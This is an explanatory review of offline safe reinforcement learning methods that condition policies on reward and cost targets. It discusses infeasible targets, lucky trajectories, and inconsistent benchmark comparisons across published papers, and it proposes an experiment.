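| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
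| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, it never exceeded 0.2. On 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps did not help Decision Transformer, but it helped ESPER follow its targets more closely.

ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clustering. Paster and colleagues tested it only with returns. If it worked equally well for pairs of reward and cost, all trips down the busy street would get the label "90 at cost 25". The best recorded reward within a cost of 10 would fall to 60, and the request for 90 would correctly count as infeasible. The policy would then have no example for that request, which was the original problem, so averaging would have to be combined with one of the other remedies.

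### Later work on luck

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still lists imitation of lucky trajectories as a limitation of return-conditioning. GAS addresses this problem with expectile regression, which penalizes errors on high outcomes more than errors on low ones, so the estimate is above the average but below the luckiest outcome.

Suppose 95% of the recorded trajectories from some state went on to earn 40 and 5% earned 90. If expectile regression weights returns above its estimate nine times as heavily as those below, it estimates about 56. If the 90s were luck, the true average is 42.5 and the estimate is too high. If they came from a better policy that always earns 90, the estimate is far too low. Expectile regression gives 56 in both cases because it uses only the distribution of returns, whereas ESPER also uses the actions.

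*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces these failures to a mismatch between how success is defined and how the policy is judged. The paper shows that when the two agree, conditioning on success improves the policy, and the remaining risk is that it changes the policy too little. In the delivery robot example, if success means earning 90 at a cost of at most 10 in a single episode, the busy street is the right choice, because it succeeds half the time and the quiet street never does. It is the wrong choice only because the constrained problem limits average cost. A user who asks for 90 at cost 10 should therefore specify whether the cost limit applies to a single episode or to the average.

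### What the frontier measure leaves out

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ε measure, the gap between PF and IPF, may fail on noisy data and in highly random environments, where a trajectory can have high reward and low cost because it is an outlier or began in a favorable state. Their analysis does not cover such datasets.

Their outlier filter would not solve the delivery robot's problem, because a quarter of all recordings are lucky trips down the busy street. Their data balancing could make it worse, because keeping a fixed number of trajectories from each grid cell makes rare outcomes look more common. Suppose a policy produced 990 trajectories with a cost of 25 and ten with a cost of 5, all with the same reward. The average cost is 24.8, but if the balancing keeps ten from each group, the average falls to 15. A cost critic trained on these data would underestimate the cost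 too, so the problem also affects methods that don't use the frontier directly.

### Starting states and remaining allowances

A policy can observe a favorable starting state before it acts, unlike the result of a lucky gamble. Suppose half of all episodes start with few obstacles and half with many, and the best recorded rewards within a cost of 10 are 90 and 50 respectively. PF(10) for the whole dataset is then 90, but a request for 90 is infeasible in half the episodes. Near-determinism does not prevent this, because the starting state can still vary. Bai and colleagues address the problem by requiring joint coverage from every starting state.

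The random obstacle layouts of the Goal and Button tasks hardly ever recur exactly. Estimating a separate frontier for each starting state therefore requires generalizing from similar layouts, as the networks in CoPDT and GAS do.

What is feasible also changes during an episode. An action that is safe with a remaining safety-cost budget of 10 may be unsafe with a budget of 2. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore replaces the fixed limit for the whole episode with a dynamic budget and excludes actions that are unsafe under it, so a smaller budget makes the policy more cautious.

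With several safety limits, the feasible reward also depends on which limit is tightest at that moment. In CORMA, Ni and colleagues train one network per limit to predict the achievable return from the state, the history and the remaining allowance for that limit. Another network, the router, sets the weight of each prediction. Each prediction is a bell curve, and if the curves are equally wide, the combined curve is centered on the weighted average of their centers. If one limit allows a return of 80 and the other allows 40, equal weights then give a target of 60, which is too high for the stricter limit. The router can avoid this by giving nearly all the weight to the stricter limit's prediction. But even 40 may be infeasible if the recorded trajectories that met one limit usually exceeded the other.

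### Moving to another environment

A policy transferred to a new environment keeps the frontier from its old one. *Safe-CDT* tests such transfers between tasks in the DSRL benchmark. It reports a mean cost of 8.56, against a limit of 30, for the transfer from CG1 to CG2 (probably CarGoal1 and CarGoal2), but safety on other pairs depended on the environment.

The low mean is encouraging but is weak evidence of what is feasible in the new environment. The policy used less than a third of its allowance, so a higher reward might have been possible. With a mean of 8.56, more than a quarter of episodes could still exceed 30, so the violation rate is the more useful measure. The paper derives a sufficient condition for safety to carry over between environments. The mixed results on other pairs are a reason to check such a condition for each move instead of assuming that one success will generalize.

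### Which remedies depend most on the frontier

The two invented examples separate the remedies clearly. The table shows what each would ideally achieve for a request of 90 at cost 10:

| Remedy | Stitching example (90 at cost 5 is possible) | Delivery robot (at most 67.5 is possible within the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 60 at cost 5 | 90 at cost 25 |
| B2R | 60 at cost 5 | 90 at cost 25 |
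| Projection onto the frontier | 60 at cost 5 | 90 at cost 25 |
| Choosing targets by running the policy (PLS) | depends on the policy | 60 at cost 5 |
| Checking actions with accurate critics | up to 90 at cost 5 | 60 at cost 5 |

Relabelling, B2R and projection depend most on the recorded frontier, and they give up reward in the first example and safety in the second. CoPDT would probably also give up safety in the second, because its high quantile favors the 90 over the 60 among recordings with a cost of 5. PLS avoids that mistake by measuring average costs, but it can find only what the trained policy already does. Critics do best in both examples if their estimates are accurate and the policy proposes the right actions.

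With a simulator, one can measure how misleading the frontier is. One can rerun the policies that produced the best trajectories and compare their average reward and cost with the recorded totals to see whether those totals were lucky. A first check would need only the original recordings. Liu and colleagues ran each version of a policy for several episodes during its training, so one could average the recordings by version and draw a frontier through the averages. If this new frontier lies well below PF, luck accounts for much of the recorded frontier.

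To detect missed combinations, one can delete every trajectory that satisfies a request, train a method on the rest, and test whether it can still meet the request. The deleted trajectories are evidence that the request is possible only if they did not satisfy it by luck, so the check for luck has to come first.

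## What the published comparisons can and cannot establish

Four papers compare a method with the same baseline, the Constrained Decision Transformer of Liu and colleagues, on tasks from the same benchmark. If the baseline scored about the same in all four, one could use it to rank the methods. On Safety-Gymnasium, the part of DSRL with the Goal, Button, Push, Circle and velocity tasks, its average normalized cost instead ranges from 1.06 to 2.73:

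| Paper | Cost limits | Baseline cost, 21 tasks | Baseline cost without the Button tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 20, 40, 80 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Bai and colleagues | 20, 40, 80 | not tested | 1.09 |
| Xue and colleagues | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 2.41 | 1.92 |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 | 2.73 | 2.02 |

Xue and colleagues themselves report an average of 2.19 across 26 tasks, five of which are velocity tasks that the other papers do not use.

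### Why the baseline's scores disagree

The choice of limits can produce a spread of this size without any difference in behavior. A policy that always incurs a cost of 36 has a normalized cost of 3.6 at a limit of 10. Its normalized cost averages 1.05 over limits of 20, 40 and 80, and 1.69 when the limit of 10 is included. The choice of tasks also affects the average. Including the four Button tasks raises the baseline's average by 0.13 in Su and colleagues' results and by 0.71 in Hu and colleagues'.

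Differences in cost limits and tasks cannot explain the gap between Su and colleagues' results and Xue and colleagues'. On the same 21 tasks, Su and colleagues' results give an average normalized cost of 1.06 over the three limits that the papers share. If tightening the limit does not raise the policy's cost, the normalized cost at the fourth limit, 10, can be at most 3.6, and the average over all four limits at most 1.7. Xue and colleagues' results give a four-limit average of 2.41, so the two baselines must have behaved differently.

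Su et al. and Bai et al. have 34 tasks in common and use identical limits, but on six of those tasks the baseline is safe in one paper and unsafe in the other. On PointPush2, for example, its normalized cost is 0.65 in Su et al. and 1.69 in Bai et al. A reader checking whether the baseline is safe on a given task may therefore get a different answer from each paper.

Different reward targets could explain much of the difference between the two papers' baseline results. Xue and colleagues took their targets from the public code of the baseline's designers, who had set them by hand for each task and cost limit. Su and colleagues copied some baseline scores from the 2023 benchmark and reproduced others, but they do not state their reward targets. On PointButton1, the baseline earned almost the same reward in the two papers (0.53 and 0.54), but its normalized cost was 1.68 in one and 5.16 in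 the other. A higher reward target could explain the higher cost, because a policy's cost can keep rising with the target after its reward has levelled off. A difference in training could also explain it, and readers cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing the targets.

Some tables also seem to mix scores from different cost limits. Hu and colleagues state a limit of 10 for every method, but their scores for three older methods (BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE) on the four Button tasks exactly match Su and colleagues' averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80. Both papers most likely copied these scores from the same source. The error, if it is one, favors the older methods, since looser limits give lower normalized costs. It does not affect the Constrained Decision Transformer, whose scores differ between the two papers.

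### What each method adds to the baseline

Comparisons within a paper are more trustworthy, because both policies face the same tasks and limits. The next table counts the tasks on which the average normalized cost was at most 1, and gives average reward and cost on Safety-Gymnasium:

| Method | Safe tasks | Safe tasks, baseline | Reward, cost | Reward, cost of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2R | 35 of 38 | 21 of 38 | 0.42, 0.73 | 0.54, 1.06 |
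| RCDT | 29 of 34 | 23 of 34 | 0.59, 0.95 | 0.55, 1.09 |
| QPT | 38 of 38 | 23 of 38 | 0.42, 0.69 | 0.51, 2.73 |
| CoPDT | 16 of 26 | 7 of 26 | 0.40, 1.11 | 0.56, 2.19 |

Relabelling has no row of its own because it is part of the Constrained Decision Transformer. The table therefore shows how other remedies compare with relabelling or, in the case of QPT, which also trains on relabelled copies, what they add to it. All four groups found their method safer than the baseline, which is fair evidence that relabelling alone can be improved on at the targets these papers used. Three of the four methods traded reward for the extra safety.

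CoPDT, which generates its own reward target, looks worst in this table. It halved the baseline's cost but still exceeded the limit on average. Much of the excess comes from two tasks, CarCircle1 and one version of Walker2d, and the average without them would be 0.94. CoPDT's test was also harder, because it used one policy for four limits, including 10, whereas the basic form of B2R trains a new policy for each limit and was scored only on the three looser ones.

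Dividing a method's cost by the baseline's does not correct for differences in cost limits. QPT's cost is 25% of the baseline's and B2R's is 69%, which makes QPT look far more effective. But suppose a method always uses 70% of its limit and the baseline always incurs a cost of 36. Averaged over limits of 20, 40 and 80, the method's normalized cost is 67% of the baseline's. At a limit of 10, it is 19%. Changing only the limits therefore produces a larger gap than the one between B2R and QPT.

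On the driving tasks, the reported gains may partly reflect a baseline that is easy to beat. The baseline's average reward was 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42 in the papers on B2R, RCDT and QPT, and the three methods raised it to 0.72, 0.69 and 0.71. These gains are similar even though the methods work in quite different ways. A second run by Su and colleagues also supports this explanation. On harddense, the baseline earned 0.08 in their main results but 0.25 when they ran it again to test stricter cost targets, and it was safe both times.

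### A policy that receives no request

The comparison with plain imitation of the safe trajectories most weakens the benchmark as a test of infeasible pairs. The imitation policy receives neither a reward target nor a cost-to-go, so it cannot respond to a request. But in Hu and colleagues' results it was safe on 37 of the 38 tasks, while QPT was safe on all 38. The imitation policy exceeded the limit only on CarCircle2, where its score also matches Su and colleagues' average over looser limits.

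Plain imitation did well against CoPDT too. Xue and colleagues ran a test where they could tune each method separately for every task. CoPDT and imitation of the safe trajectories both had an average reward of 0.39, and imitation had the lower average cost, 0.92 compared with 0.99. But imitation exceeded the cost limit on eight tasks, compared with three for CoPDT, and it needed a separate policy for every limit.

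The number of safe tasks is weak evidence of how a policy resolves a conflict between its targets. The reward column is more informative, because a policy that ignores the requested targets cannot earn more reward when the user allows a higher safety cost. But the scores cover only the targets that the researchers chose to request.

### Choosing the best configuration

For each method, Hu and colleagues report the configuration with the highest reward among those with a normalized cost below 1. If no configuration meets that limit, they report the one with the lowest cost. This follows the order of priorities in the constrained problem, and a user with a simulator could choose a configuration the same way before deployment.

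As a measurement, however, the rule favors lucky runs, because a configuration whose true cost is slightly above the limit can pass if its test episodes happen to go well. Hu and colleagues do not mention using new episodes for the final score, and their results cluster just below the limit. Of the 76 costs they report for QPT and the Constrained Decision Transformer, 23 lie between 0.90 and 1.00 and none between 1.01 and 1.20. In Su and colleagues' results for the Constrained Decision Transformer, five lie in each range. Some clustering is natural, since the most rewarding safe configuration will often have a cost close to the limit, but new episodes would probably push some of the 23 over it.

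The more important drawback here is that the rule discards any reward target that led to a violation if the configurations include another target that was safe. This removes the requests on which the remedies would differ most.

The rule could also explain how QPT compares with B2R. Su and colleagues tested B2R at a limit of 10 on a few tasks, which allows a rough comparison at the same limit. Each cell gives reward and then normalized cost:

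| Task | B2R | QPT |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.65, 0.81 | 0.68, 0.95 |
| easysparse | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.70, 0.98 |
| mediummean | 0.75, 0.06 | 0.97, 0.66 |
| AntVelocity | 0.98, 0.45 | 0.99, 0.78 |

QPT earned more reward and incurred more cost than B2R on all four tasks. QPT's critics may have found better actions, or B2R may have received a lower reward target. B2R's scores are also not very stable. Its cost on AntVelocity was 0.45 in this comparison but 0.99 in another test at the same limit.

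Tuning can change a score by more than the choice of method does. Xue and colleagues also tested FISOR, which learns which states are safe and does not take a cost limit as input. With one setting for all tasks, FISOR's average normalized cost was 1.37 and its reward was 0.36. With a setting chosen for each task, the cost fell to 0.32 and the reward to 0.25. Tuning CoPDT for each task lowered its cost only from 1.11 to 0.99. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of tuning trials.

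### Violations inside an average

All of these costs are averages over episodes, so a policy can count as safe and still exceed the limit in many of them. A normalized cost of 0.8 guarantees only that at least a fifth of the episodes stay below the limit.

An average over cost limits can also hide a violation at a single limit. Easysparse is one of B2R's 35 successes, with an average normalized cost of 0.70, but in a separate test at a limit of 20, B2R's normalized cost was 1.08.

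The averages also come entirely from simulators. The physics, the rules for what counts as a violation and the delay before a cost is reported are the same in testing as in the recorded data. Xue and colleagues list use on physical robots as future work. A remedy that depends on accurate cost estimates or an exact countdown could degrade more on physical robots than one that only imitates safe behavior, but these comparisons can't show whether it would.

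### Why one tuned pair is weak evidence

Even a perfectly measured score would describe a policy at only one reward target for each cost limit, and it may reveal little about how the policy behaves at other targets. The two smoothed policies from the earlier example respond almost identically to the feasible request for a reward of 60 at cost 10, so a benchmark that used this pair of targets would rate them as equal. But they usually take opposite actions when the requested reward is 90.

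Researchers reasonably tune the reward target to learn what a method can achieve when used well. An infeasible pair of targets usually comes from a user who does not know the data, and the question is then how badly the policy can go wrong.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

A direct test would use an environment small enough for researchers to calculate which targets are achievable. If they know the probability of every transition, they can use linear programming to find the highest average reward for each limit on average cost, then compare this true frontier with the recorded one. The environment should contain both a shared state, as in the stitching example, and a gamble like the delivery robot's busy street, so that the recorded frontier would be too low for some requests and too high for others.

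The comparison would give every remedy the same recordings, network and number of tuning trials. It should start from a policy trained without relabelled copies, then add relabelling, B2R's filter and shift, projection and critics, first separately and then in combination. It would need the version of B2R that handles several limits. Researchers would finish all tuning on feasible target pairs before testing infeasible ones, so that no one could adjust a method after seeing how it handled the infeasible pairs.

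They would then run each policy on a grid of requests, for example nine reward targets at each of five cost limits. For every pair they would record the reward shortfall, the average cost above the limit and the share of episodes over the limit, and plot each against how far the request lies beyond the recorded frontier. In the invented dataset, a request for a reward of 90 at cost 10 is 30 units of reward beyond the frontier. It is also 20 units of cost beyond the frontier, because the lowest-cost trajectory that earned at least 90 had a cost of 30. If a remedy keeps the policy within the cost limit, its cost curve should stay flat as this distance grows.

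The reward shortfall should be measured from the highest reward actually achievable within the safety-cost limit, as well as from the requested reward. When a request is infeasible, every policy that respects the limit falls short of it, so measuring only from the request would make even a policy that earned the maximum possible reward look like a failure.

The precision of a comparison also depends on the number of test episodes. If a policy exceeds its limit in 10% of episodes, a test of 60 episodes estimates that share with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 with a margin of about 2. Comparisons need more training runs too, because extra episodes of one policy don't show how the next training run would turn out.

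The computing time would be modest. Su and colleagues report about two hours of training per task on one graphics card. At that rate, ten training runs for each of six versions would take 120 hours, and probably less in a small environment. The targets are inputs to the policy, so testing the whole grid of targets would need no further training.

Xue and colleagues have run parts of this experiment. They tested a grid of targets on PointButton1, but only with the Constrained Decision Transformer. Their deletion experiment compared two methods on infeasible requests, but used a single limit and did not vary how far the requests lay beyond the frontier.

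In 2026, Hu and colleagues compared two policies over a range of cost limits, though with adjusted reward targets. Tests by Bai and colleagues the same year come closer to testing infeasible targets, because they removed the most rewarding trajectories, which can lower the recorded frontier and make a feasible request infeasible. On the Hopper task, removing the top 40% lowered the Constrained Decision Transformer's reward from 0.61 to 0.27 and raised its normalized cost from 0.22 to 0.73. RCDT's reward fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and its cost rose from 0.45 to 0.74, so both policies moved closer to the cost limit. But Bai and colleagues report their results by the share of trajectories kept, and the same share can lower the frontier substantially at one cost limit and not at all at another.
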